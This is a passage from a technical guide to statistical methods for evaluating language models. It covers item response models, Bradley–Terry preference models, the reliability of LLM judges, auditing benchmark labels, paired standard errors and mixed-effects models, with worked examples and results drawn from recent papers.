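The model can also be used to compare policies that answered different prompts. If A answered only the hardest prompts and B only the easiest, their success rates would be 27% and 88%, or −1 and 2 in log-odds. Adding the prompt difficulties, 2 and −2, to these log-odds recovers the abilities of 1 and 0. This works only if the difficulties are on one scale, so other policies must have answered both kinds of prompt.

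The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)).

On a prompt of difficulty 0.5 with a discrimination of 0.2, A succeeds 52% of the time and B 48%. If the discrimination is 2 instead, A succeeds 73% of the time and B 27%.

For grades from 1 to K, the graded-response model replaces the single difficulty with a rising series of thresholds:

P(grade is k or higher) = σ(a(θ − b(k))), for k = 2, …, K.

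With three grades, thresholds of −1 and 1, and a discrimination of 1, an answer of quality 0 has a 27% chance of getting a 1, a 46% chance of getting a 2 and a 27% chance of getting a 3.

The respondent need not be a policy, and the item need not be a prompt.

| Use | Respondent | Item | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with known answers | Policy | Prompt | Right or wrong |
| Rubric | Answer | Criterion | Pass or fail |
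| Check of a judge's consistency | Answer | One wording of the judge's instructions | Grade |
| Audit of a preference benchmark | Judge or reward model | Pair of answers with a reference label | Agrees with the label or not |

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the policy as an examinee, the prompt as an item, and the judge as a rater who may be strict or lenient. The goal is to estimate the policy's ability independently of the particular prompts and judges used. If the recorded outcome is a win or loss against a baseline, a prompt's difficulty describes how hard it is to beat the baseline on that prompt, much like AlpacaEval's instruction term.

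### When the results differ from plain averages

If every model answers every prompt, the Rasch model cannot change the ranking. Its estimates depend only on success totals, so models with equal totals get the same ability, and prompts with equal totals get the same difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) prefers fitted difficulties to failure rates because difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are, but Rasch difficulties fitted to complete data don't depend on which models failed, only on how many.

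Richer item response models can assign different difficulties to questions with the same success rate. In *RIDE* (2025), two maths questions each had a success rate of 37.14%, but their fitted difficulties were 0.599 and 0.778, because four strong models solved the first and failed the second.

The two-parameter model can also rank policies differently from their raw success rates, because it weights each success by the prompt's discrimination. A success on a prompt with discrimination 2 counts four times as much as one on a prompt with discrimination 0.5. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that accuracy and fitted ability correlated at 0.99 on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, and 0.96 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Yet 23–31% of the models moved by more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. The paper's explanation is that models get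 extra credit for solving hard questions, but the two-parameter model gives that credit only if the hard questions are also more discriminating. The moves alone don't show which ranking is better.

With plenty of complete data, the choice of method often matters little. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, applied 72 ranking methods to 20 models that had each attempted four sets of 30 competition maths questions 80 times. The other methods' rankings had a mean Kendall's τ of 0.93 to 0.95 with the ranking by average accuracy, and 19 to 34 of them gave exactly the same order. Because average accuracy was the standard of comparison, these results show that the methods agree with it, but not that it ranks the models correctly.

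### Fitting and checking a model

Fitting the model means choosing the abilities and item parameters that make the observed responses most probable. The data don't fix the scale's zero point or unit. As in the Bradley–Terry model, predictions depend on differences, so adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the discriminations also changes none. A common solution is to give the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

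The direction of the scale can also be undetermined. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model of Chatbot Arena votes that gives each voter a discrimination parameter. Without a constraint, two of five runs ranked the language models in one order and three in the exact reverse, because flipping the sign of every strength and every discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged. They therefore required the discriminations to add up to 1, which assumes that most people vote sensibly.

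#### Priors

If every model above some ability succeeds on a prompt and every model below it fails, the prompt's best-fitting discrimination is infinite. A prior prevents this by making extreme values less probable. A log-normal prior also rules out negative discriminations, which the normal priors in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) allow.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured how much priors help. They collected responses from up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks, split the models into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each half. Without priors, the 25 most discriminating prompts in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%. A researcher who uses a model fitted without priors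 to pick the most discriminating prompts is therefore largely picking chance results.

#### Checks

A researcher can start by testing whether the data justify the extra parameters. On all eight safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the Rasch assumption that all prompts discriminate equally, but adding parameters for lucky guesses and careless slips rarely improved the fit enough to justify them.

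Item response models also assume local independence: once ability is known, success on one item says nothing about success on another. Ten questions about the same document may violate this, and the model then treats repeated evidence as new evidence and becomes overconfident. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, faced this problem with 17 language models that graded students' answers, since many answers belonged to the same question. They added a term for how well each grader handles each question:

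P(grader i is correct on answer j) = σ(θ(i) − b(j) + u(i, question)).

The result was checked on both simulated and real data. When the model was refitted to data simulated from the first fit, the recovered grader abilities correlated with the originals at over 0.99, and the answer difficulties at about 0.90. This shows that the procedure works if the model is right, but it can't show whether the model is right. The real data were then split in half. Grader abilities estimated separately from two halves of the answers correlated at over 0.99, but answer difficulties estimated separately from two halves of the graders correlated at only about 0.79. Seventeen graders are evidently enough to find the broad pattern of difficulty, but not to estimate each answer's difficulty precisely.

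The most direct check is held-out prediction, in which the researcher hides some responses at random, fits the model to the rest, and compares its predicted probabilities with the hidden responses. A fair baseline is a simple model that uses each policy's and each prompt's average, since almost any model will beat a guess of 50%. To test predictions on new prompts, the researcher has to hide every response to some prompts. The model then has no data from which to estimate those prompts' difficulty or discrimination, so it may lose most of its advantage over a plain ranking.

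### Preferences between two answers

When policies i and j answer the same prompt x, a shared difficulty cancels, just as the prompt effect does in a subtraction. Discrimination remains:

log-odds that i beats j on x = a(x) × (θ(i) − θ(j)).

With an ability gap of 1, the stronger policy wins 55% of the time on prompts with discrimination 0.2 and 88% of the time on prompts with discrimination 2. Setting the discrimination a(x) to 1 for every prompt gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Discrimination can change the size of a lead but can't reverse it, whereas the prompt features in the contextual Bradley–Terry model can.

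The Fisher information of a vote measures how much it reveals about the gap. It equals a² × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a win. In this example, it is 0.42 for the sharper prompt and 0.01 for the duller one, so one vote on the sharper prompt gives as much information as about 42 votes on the other.

According to *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021), Hopkins and May used item response theory in 2013 to rank translation systems from human comparisons, and Otani and colleagues added a baseline translation in 2016. Arena votes are less suitable for this method because one vote per prompt is far too few to estimate a prompt's discrimination.

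#### A test against plain Bradley–Terry

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, avoided the shortage of votes by having 18 models answer all of their 2,100 questions and comparing the answers with a reward model. In three of four subject areas, they also used questions with known answers. Their method fits one set of abilities to both kinds of data. It uses the two-parameter formula for each model's probability of success, p, and assumes that

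P(i beats j on x) = σ(γ × (p(i, x) − p(j, x))),

where γ is a fitted constant with a default of 4. Difficulty doesn't cancel here, because preference depends on the gap between success rates. For policies A and B in the Rasch example, the gaps of 7, 23 and 15 points give A win probabilities of 57%, 72% and 65%. This assumption is natural for maths, where two wrong answers may be equally useless, but less so for essays.

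Li and colleagues compared the method with a Bradley–Terry model fitted only to the reward-model comparisons.

| | Coding | Maths | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on held-out pairs, Bradley–Terry | 80.9% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Correct on held-out pairs, DualEval | 77.8% | 68.2% | 78.0% |
| Correlation with Arena's human ranking, Bradley–Terry | 0.851 | 0.860 | 0.874 |
| Correlation with Arena's human ranking, DualEval | 0.845 | 0.703 | 0.833 |

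Plain Bradley–Terry did better than DualEval in every column. This does not show that difficulty and discrimination are useless, because DualEval also had to fit the questions with known answers, which rank the models differently. Its discriminations are also always positive, so it favours the model it rates higher on every question, and counting correct predictions mostly tests the order of the models.

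The known answers helped when the reward model was worse. With a public reward model instead of Arena's own, DualEval's correlations with Arena's ranking were 0.789, 0.692 and 0.657, compared with 0.511, 0.536 and 0.247 for Bradley–Terry. However, DualEval still predicted fewer held-out pairs correctly than Bradley–Terry did.

#### Discriminations for voters and judges

Discrimination can also be a property of the voter who compares the answers. The model by Liu and colleagues gives voter k a discrimination a(k), so the log-odds that voter k prefers model i to model j are a(k) × (θ(i) − θ(j)). A value near zero means the voter's choices have little to do with the overall ranking, and a negative value means the voter tends to prefer weaker models.

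They tested it on 4,321 of the 33,000 votes in an early Arena dataset, keeping only the 42 people with at least 50 votes each. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen win a higher probability than a randomly chosen loss. On held-out votes it was 0.758, compared with 0.750 for plain Bradley–Terry, and each figure had a margin of about 0.007, so the gain is small and uncertain. The model was more useful for finding bad voters. When the researchers reversed or randomised some people's votes, the model gave nearly all of those people negative discriminations.

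*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to language-model judges. Ten judges compared answers by 20 models from early Arena conversations. The framework's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.9955 with the human ranking, compared with 0.9699 when all judges counted equally. It put GPT-4 first instead of third, but GPT-4's lead over Claude-v1 was 0.003, with confidence intervals about 0.4 wide, so the data don't establish which of the two was better.

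In another test, with six weak judges and two strong ones, discriminations ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. At an ability gap of 1, the least discriminating judge would choose the better model 51% of the time and the most discriminating one 97%. These numbers measure agreement with the panel's own ranking. If most judges prefer long answers, a judge who ignores length will look unreliable and lose influence.

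*Accounting for Bias* suggests adding a term for each judge's affinity for each policy, and another for the position of the answer. Separating a policy's ability from one judge's affinity for it requires several judges.

### Linking prompts through a shared rubric

Bradley–Terry scores for answers to different prompts have no common zero. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-step method to solve this problem for search engines, where a judge compares documents found for the same query.

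1. The judge scores the documents for a query in groups of ten. The method keeps only the differences between scores and fits a Bradley–Terry score s to each document.
2. The judge answers five yes/no questions about each document, from whether it is on the right topic to whether it treats the topic in depth.
3. An item response model finds the shift α and the stretch τ for each query that best predict these answers:

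P(document passes criterion c) = σ(a(c) × (τ × s + α − b(c))).

Each criterion has the same difficulty and discrimination for every query, which puts all the documents on one scale. Suppose two queries both have τ = 1 and a best document with s = 1, but α is −1 for the first query and 2 for the second. The two documents' calibrated scores are then 0 and 3. Their probabilities of passing the criterion "directly answers the question" (fitted difficulty 0.71, discrimination 1.16) are about 30% and 93%. Centring each query's scores would remove this difference in quality.

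Because τ is positive, the order within each query stays the same. The stretch is worth estimating separately because it varied about threefold between queries, so the same Bradley–Terry gap could mean a small difference in relevance for one query and a large one for another. The fit also passed a check for local independence. The average correlation between answers to two criteria fell from 0.60 to 0.12 after accounting for the calibrated score.

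The best evidence comes from 46 people who graded 2,268 documents without seeing the scores. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The calibrated scores ranked a useful document above a useless one 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the benchmarks' original labels, which produced many ties because they were only yes or no.

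The human grades matter because the method can't detect a judge that applies the criteria inconsistently. If the judge is lenient on legal queries, α will make all legal documents look better. The criteria also have to cover a range of difficulty. In tests with fifteen other rubrics, the clear differences between search systems remained unless the rubric ignored the query or all its criteria were at one end of the scale. The same approach could put answers to different chat prompts on one scale, but it would need criteria suited to chat and a new comparison with human grades.

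*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly treats criteria as items to score several answers to one prompt. It assumes that better answers are more likely to pass each criterion. A criterion that limits answers to 100 words could break this assumption, because the best answers may be longer.

### Testing judges as measuring instruments

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used the graded-response model to examine seven judges that rated summaries, dialogues, chatbot answers and images. They gave each judge its usual instructions and three slightly altered versions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. In the model, each of the four versions has its own discrimination and thresholds, but they share one estimate of each answer's quality.

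The diagnosis starts with consistency. For each version, the researchers measure how widely the estimated quality varies among answers that received the same grade, and they require this spread to differ by less than 10% between versions. They also calculate

reliability = variance of the estimated qualities / (that variance + average uncertainty of the estimates),

and require at least 0.7. A judge that meets both conditions can still be wrong: one that graded purely by length would be highly reliable.

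The second stage therefore compares the judge with people, using the range of the estimated qualities and the distance between the two distributions. Neither measure shows whether the judge and the people agree about particular answers. A judge could match the human distribution exactly while giving the grades to the wrong answers, so the comparison also needs a within-prompt correlation.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, asked whether people and judges find the same things hard to rate. Their data were 1,600 news summaries, which eight people and 17 small open-weight judges had rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. They fitted an extension of the Rasch model separately to the people and the judges:

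log-odds of grade c + 1 rather than c = quality − rater's severity − severity of the criterion − threshold(c).

They then measured how far the actual ratings were from the model's predictions. A large average error means the summary was hard to rate on that criterion, even after allowing for strict raters and poor summaries.

People and judges agreed moderately about quality, with a Spearman correlation of 0.371, but hardly at all about what was hard to rate (0.089). When Cong and colleagues used only the three expert raters and the seven largest judges, the correlation was 0.688 for quality and 0.092 for difficulty. The judges had the most trouble checking summaries against their source, where 75% of ratings counted as hard for them, compared with 51% for people. Coherence was harder for people, with 57% of ratings counted as hard, compared with 35% for the judges.

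Noise probably explains part of the low correlation, because each human figure averages the errors of only eight raters, or three in the expert version. But noise would not produce such different results for consistency and coherence. A judge's uncertainty is therefore a poor predictor of which answers people would disagree about.

### Finding faulty items

Strong models should agree with a benchmark's labels more often than weak ones. If they agree less often on some item, the label may be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this idea to check 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which test reward models and judges. They had 114 models choose the best answer to each item and fitted a four-parameter model:

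P(agrees with the label) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

Here c is the rate of agreement at very low ability, and d is the rate at very high ability. For each item, Land and Bikel compared how well d = 1 and d = 0 fit the data. With d = 1, the most able models always agree with the label, and with d = 0 they never do. If d = 0 fits better, the item is suspicious.

Faulty items could distort the estimates of model ability used to detect them. The researchers therefore estimated the models' abilities first, using 16,300 items on which better models clearly did better, and kept those estimates fixed while fitting each item.

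GPT-5.4, which combined the verdicts of several strong models, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. This check is not independent of the method, because both rely on strong models being right. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the label achieved 91.5%, so most of the benefit is available without item response theory.

Some of the errors came from how the benchmarks were built. For example, RM-Bench pairs a deliberately brief "good" answer with a detailed answer that contains a planted flaw, but the brevity can be a worse fault than the planted flaw.

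The audit also found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its developers may have trained it on similar data or tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, but Land and Bikel could not tell which. Either way, its score on these benchmarks probably overstates how well it judges new answers.

### What goes wrong and what helps

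Most preference evaluations have far fewer respondents than a school exam. If five policies each answer a prompt once, there are only six possible totals, and the prompts that all or none of them pass have no finite difficulty. The Rasch model can then distinguish just four levels of difficulty. Priors keep the estimates finite but can't supply the missing information. It helps more to sample several answers from each policy, to take the difficulties from a larger panel that has answered the same prompts, or to estimate one discrimination for each category of prompts. (Mixed-effects models take a related approach and treat prompt effects as random draws from a common distribution.)

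Analysts usually drop prompts that every model passes or every model fails. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items, or 8%, because all the generative models gave the same answer. Dropped prompts are still worth keeping, because one that every model fails may have a wrong label, or a future model may be the first to solve it. Analysts should also report how many prompts they dropped, because a test on which the models mostly tie should be interpreted differently from one that separates them.

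A single ability score can combine largely unrelated skills. In the safety data, one factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' results on the eight benchmarks, and three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that looked harmful, and success on the two kinds of test correlated at −0.67 to −0.77. Averaging the two kinds of result into one "safety" score would hide this trade-off.

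The usual remedy is to fit separate abilities. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* instead places models and items on a map, where a model does better on nearby items than its overall ability predicts. The ranking of the models can therefore change from item to item, which the two-parameter model doesn't allow.

More dimensions don't always improve predictions. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that a single score per language model doesn't fit Arena votes, but that using several numbers per language model predicts new votes almost no better. The success of Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which takes the prompt itself as input, suggests that information about the prompts may be more useful than extra dimensions for each language model.

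Items that favour weaker models need a human check before they are deleted, because some have wrong labels but others measure a different skill. If a single ability mostly reflected willingness to refuse, harmless requests that look dangerous would have negative discriminations even though nothing is wrong with them. Automatically removing every prompt that contradicts the ranking makes the ranking look more consistent than it is.

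Even well-estimated item parameters become less useful over time. A prompt with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 has a Fisher information of 0.25 for a policy of ability 0 but only 0.045 for one of ability 3, so measuring the stronger policy equally well takes more than five times as many such prompts. Difficulties can also change if developers train new models on similar prompts. Li and colleagues recommend refitting as models improve. As with a change of baseline, some models should answer both the old and the new prompts to link the two scales. A prompt whose difficulty has dropped sharply compared with the others may have leaked into training data.

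Ageing matters most for short tests built from the most informative prompts. In the DualEval data, ranking 18 models on only the top 10% of questions by Fisher information gave a Spearman correlation of at least 0.95 with the full ranking, but the item parameters had been fitted to those same models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a stricter test on models left out of the fitting. They found that about ten questions, chosen one at a time to suit each model, were enough to estimate its score on several benchmarks.

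The savings depend on how much the questions vary in discrimination. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the standard deviation of discrimination was 97% of the mean on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge, but only 46% on SimpleSafety, where careful selection saves less. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the questions in HellaSwag and the yes/no test BoolQ were so alike in difficulty and discrimination that the tests gave little information at any level of ability.

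Selecting discriminating prompts also changes the population of prompts that the test represents. If users mostly ask easy questions that every policy handles well, a test made only of discriminating prompts will exaggerate the difference they would notice. Such a test can still rank the policies, but measuring the size of the gap requires a representative sample of prompts.

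## Paired comparisons and mixed-effects models

An item response model estimates the difficulty and discrimination of every prompt, but often an analyst only wants to know whether one policy is better than another on average, and whether the difference could be due to chance. If both policies answered the same prompts, the analyst only needs to subtract one score from the other on each prompt and examine the differences. Mixed-effects models extend this idea to many policies, several judges and repeated answers.

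### Two policies on the same prompts

Suppose policies A and B each answer the same n prompts once. In the notation used earlier, the difference between their scores on prompt x is

D(x) = ability(A) − ability(B) + d(A, x) − d(B, x) + error(A, x) − error(B, x).

The prompt effect b(x) cancels, leaving the real gap between the policies, the model-by-prompt interaction, and error, which covers chance variation in the answers and in their scores. The average of D(x) estimates the gap, and its standard error is

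SE = (standard deviation of D) / √n.

Let V(prompt), V(interaction) and V(error) be the variances of the three components of a single score. If each policy answers its own n prompts, the difference between the two averages has a variance of

2 × (V(prompt) + V(interaction) + V(error)) / n.

If they answer the same prompts, the variance is

2 × (V(interaction) + V(error)) / n.

When each policy gives K answers to every prompt, V(error)/K replaces V(error). The table applies these formulas to variances of 1.0 for prompts, 0.2 for the interaction and 0.3 for error.

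| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Answers from each policy | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 for each policy, none shared | 1 | 200 | 0.122 |
| 200 shared | 1 | 200 | 0.071 |
| 200 shared | 10 | 2,000 | 0.048 |
| 400 shared | 1 | 400 | 0.050 |

Sharing the prompts requires no extra answers and lowers the standard error by 42%. Ten answers per prompt lower it further, but doubling the number of prompts lowers it almost as much with a fifth as many answers. Even unlimited answers to the same 200 prompts could not bring the standard error below 0.045, because the interaction would remain.

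*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the paired approach for language models. The benefit of pairing depends on how strongly the two policies' scores correlate across prompts. If the scores have equal variances, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the paper's formula gives a half.) If different prompts are hard for the two policies, the correlation can be negative. The paired standard error is then larger than the unpaired one, but it is still the correct one to use.

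Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 5% level,

n = 7.85 × (variance of D) / δ².

In the example above, D has a variance of 1, so detecting a gap of 0.2 takes 197 shared prompts. With separate prompts, it would take 589 per policy.

### Related prompts and repeated answers

These formulas assume that each difference gives independent information, which is not true of several answers to the same prompt. With ten answers from each policy to each of 200 prompts, an analyst could pair the answers to get 2,000 differences. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.022, less than half the correct value of 0.048. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns against this mistake. An analyst can avoid it by averaging each policy's answers to a prompt first, then calculating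 the standard error from the 200 differences between averages.

Different prompts can also be related. A test may ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into many languages. If policy A does unusually well on one of these questions, it will probably do well on the others. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each group of related prompts before squaring them:

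SE = (1/n) × √( Σ [Σ (D(x) − average D)]² ),

where the inner sum covers the prompts in one group and the outer sum covers the groups. If the deviations in a group point the same way, their sum is large and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on results from Anthropic's models. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, and 1.10 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. These figures apply to a single model's average score. The ratio may be smaller for the difference between two models' scores, because a passage's difficulty largely cancels out if it is hard for both.

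Some results, such as ranks, have no simple formula for their standard error. Analysts can estimate it with the bootstrap, which simulates new tests by resampling the prompts.

1. Average each policy's repeated answers to a prompt.
2. Draw n prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the policies' scores on a prompt together. If prompts are related, draw whole groups.
3. Recalculate the ranking or other result.
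4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*Scoring What Matters* (2026) used both this method and one that keeps the prompts fixed and resamples only the repeated runs. The fixed-prompt version shows how much the result would change if someone reran the same test, but not how much it would change with other prompts of the same kind.

For right-or-wrong scores, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that the paired standard error, the bootstrap and the sign test lead to nearly the same answer. If A does better on W(A) prompts and B does better on W(B), all three amount to calculating

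z = (W(A) − W(B)) / √(W(A) + W(B)).

Suppose A does better on 70 of 500 prompts, B does better on 50, and they tie on the rest. Then z is 1.83, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

### More prompts or more answers?

Repeated answers help most when error is large compared with the interaction. Wang measured both on more than 100,000 pairs of models, using tests with right and wrong answers. Wang calls the variation between a model's answers to the same question "prediction noise" and the variation due to the choice of questions "data noise". When two models answer the same questions, the data noise in the difference between their scores comes from the interaction.

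Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

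Wang also found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's accuracy when there is one answer per question. On a 500-question test where the models score about 50%, this error is 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about 4.4 points is usually not significant.

A single model's score is harder to estimate precisely than the difference between two models, because differences in difficulty between questions don't cancel. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) generated 20 versions of each of 100 maths question templates. A model's accuracy in one language had a standard error of 2.29 points. Going from 10 to 20 versions per template lowered this by only 3%, while halving it would take about 400 templates. The ranking of models was much more stable, and a ranking from ten templates correlated at 0.96 with the full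 one. We would expect this if the templates' difficulty mostly cancels between models, although wide gaps between the models would also make the ranking more stable.

For a fixed number of answers, using new prompts is better than repeating old ones, because each new prompt reduces both the interaction and the error in the average. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for scores from several judges. Repeated answers make sense when good prompts are scarce or expensive. Wang's measurements don't cover preference scores or correct for related questions, so repeats may be more or less useful in a preference evaluation.

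Lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, is not a substitute for averaging. On the programming test CRUXEval, Wang found that prediction noise was smaller at a temperature of 0.2 than at 0.8, but data noise was larger, so the total was about the same. A lower temperature also changes the behaviour being tested.

### The mixed-effects model

When there are several policies and judges, one formula can describe all the scores:

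score = average + model + prompt + model-by-prompt interaction + judge + error.

In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, an analyst would write this as

score ~ model + (1 | prompt) + (1 | model:prompt) + (1 | judge).

The terms in brackets are random effects, and the model term is a fixed effect. A fixed effect gives each named level its own estimate, which suits policies because the evaluation is meant to compare those particular policies. A random effect treats the levels as draws from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. This suits prompts because the result should usually apply to other prompts of the same kind.

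A fixed effect for judges is appropriate if the conclusion concerns one particular panel, and a random effect if it concerns judges in general. But data from only a few judges give little information about judges in general. In a simulated example with three judge models, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) estimated the variance in judges' severity at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

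The design also determines which effects an analyst can estimate. Policies and prompts are crossed if every policy answers every prompt, so an analyst can separate the effect of a strong policy from that of an easy prompt. Questions are nested within passages if each question belongs to only one passage.

#### What random prompts allow one to conclude

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In the example with 200 shared prompts and ten answers to each, the standard error is 0.017 for a conclusion about those 200 prompts alone, because only the error term matters. It rises to 0.048 for a conclusion about similar prompts in general, because the interaction counts too. Two models may therefore differ significantly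 on a benchmark but not on the wider population, as NIST, the US standards agency, notes in *New Report*, its summary of the work.

#### Shrinkage

Random effects pull uncertain estimates towards the average, as shrunken centring does. Suppose a policy's lead in one category of prompts is 0.5 points larger than its overall lead, with a standard error of 0.3, and that such departures from the overall lead have a true standard deviation of 0.2. A model with a random effect for each policy and category multiplies the 0.5 by

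0.2² / (0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.31,

which leaves 0.15. Small categories shrink most, so they are less likely to top a list of a policy's strengths by chance, but shrinkage also understates genuine exceptions.

#### Leaving out the prompt term

With complete data and two policies, the mixed-effects model gives the same test as a paired comparison. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows this and the effect of omitting the prompt term from the formula. Six small open models answered 1,497 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. With a random effect for subject only, the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 percentage points. Adding a random effect for each question lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from paired comparisons.

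Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly in separate paired tests, but only three did after correction for the number of tests. Two of those three also differed significantly in the mixed-effects model, and the third narrowly missed the significance threshold.

A random effect for each subject does not replace the clustered standard error when comparing models. If a subject is equally hard for both models, its effect cancels out of the difference between their scores. But if one model is better at history and the other at physics, the differences within each subject are correlated. The formula then needs a model-by-subject term, which Mandujano Reyes's formula lacks.

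#### The logistic version for votes

Votes are wins or losses, so the model predicts log-odds instead of scores:

log-odds that A beats B on prompt x = δ + u(x).

Here δ is A's lead on a typical prompt, and the random effect u(x), which has mean zero, represents the interaction. An analyst can add a term for answer order or for each judge.

A's win rate on a typical prompt can differ from its overall win rate. If δ is 1 and u(x) has a standard deviation of 2, A wins 73% of the time on a typical prompt but 65% of the time across all prompts. A report should specify which rate it gives. Estimating the spread of u(x) requires several votes on at least some prompts. Under this simple model, one vote per prompt, as is usual on Arena, is enough to estimate the overall win rate but not how much A's lead varies across prompts.

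Keller and colleagues applied logistic-type models to right-or-wrong answers from 22 models on three benchmarks. On the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, the logistic-type models gave narrower intervals for accuracy on the wider population than simple averages did. This gain depends on extra assumptions about the data, some of which the analyst can check.

### Judges and hidden measurement error

If the same judge scores both policies, its general strictness cancels out of the difference between their scores, just as the prompt effect does. Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the 80 questions in MT-Bench and grade one another's answers from 1 to 10. The average grade for Gemini 3 Flash ranged from 8.02 to 9.88 depending on the judge, but its lead over GPT-5.2 ranged only from −0.47, when GPT-5.2 itself was the judge, to +0.19.

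A judge's preference for one policy's answers doesn't cancel out in a paired comparison. To measure it, the formula needs a judge-by-model term, (1 | model:judge). Zhu and colleagues found that such preferences were large enough to change the winner. When they picked one judge at random, the top model differed from the five-judge panel's choice in about half of the simulated evaluations. This rate was about the same with 5 or 50 answers per question, because more answers don't reduce a judge's bias. Rotating through the five judges, with the same number of judgments, lowered the rate to 20% with 5 answers and 0.2% with 50. The test can't detect a bias that all five judges share, though, because the panel's average was the standard.

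Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much uncertainty ordinary error bars miss when they leave out the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In applications to safety and political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. For the safety application, three judges labelled 141 answers from four models as safe or unsafe. The table shows the main sources of variance in the average safety rating.

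| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges responding differently to the wording of the instructions | 12.4% |
| Repeated judgments by the same judge | Under 0.5% |

Averaging over three judges and three wordings would halve the standard error but require nine times as many judgments as using a single judge and wording. Using three judges, five wordings and eight repetitions would require 120 times as many and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

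Messing also used 4,676 Chatbot Arena battles to simulate how often a 95% interval from one judge and one wording contains the true value. The true value here was the average over three judges and five wordings, not the human votes. Coverage was reasonable with 100 battles but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the interval narrowed but stayed centred on that judge's own average. Averaging also improved agreement with the human votes, from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges graded each answer and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared two answers.

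These variance shares describe an average score, so they don't apply directly to the difference between two policies. Some of the 43.8% reflects judges' general strictness, which cancels when each judge scores both policies. Messing's model also leaves out the judge-by-policy interaction, which doesn't cancel and so can reverse a ranking.

Another of Messing's analyses compares models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents. The published error bars reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools), the intervals widened and overlapped for all 16 pairs.

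### When the interaction is larger than the differences between models

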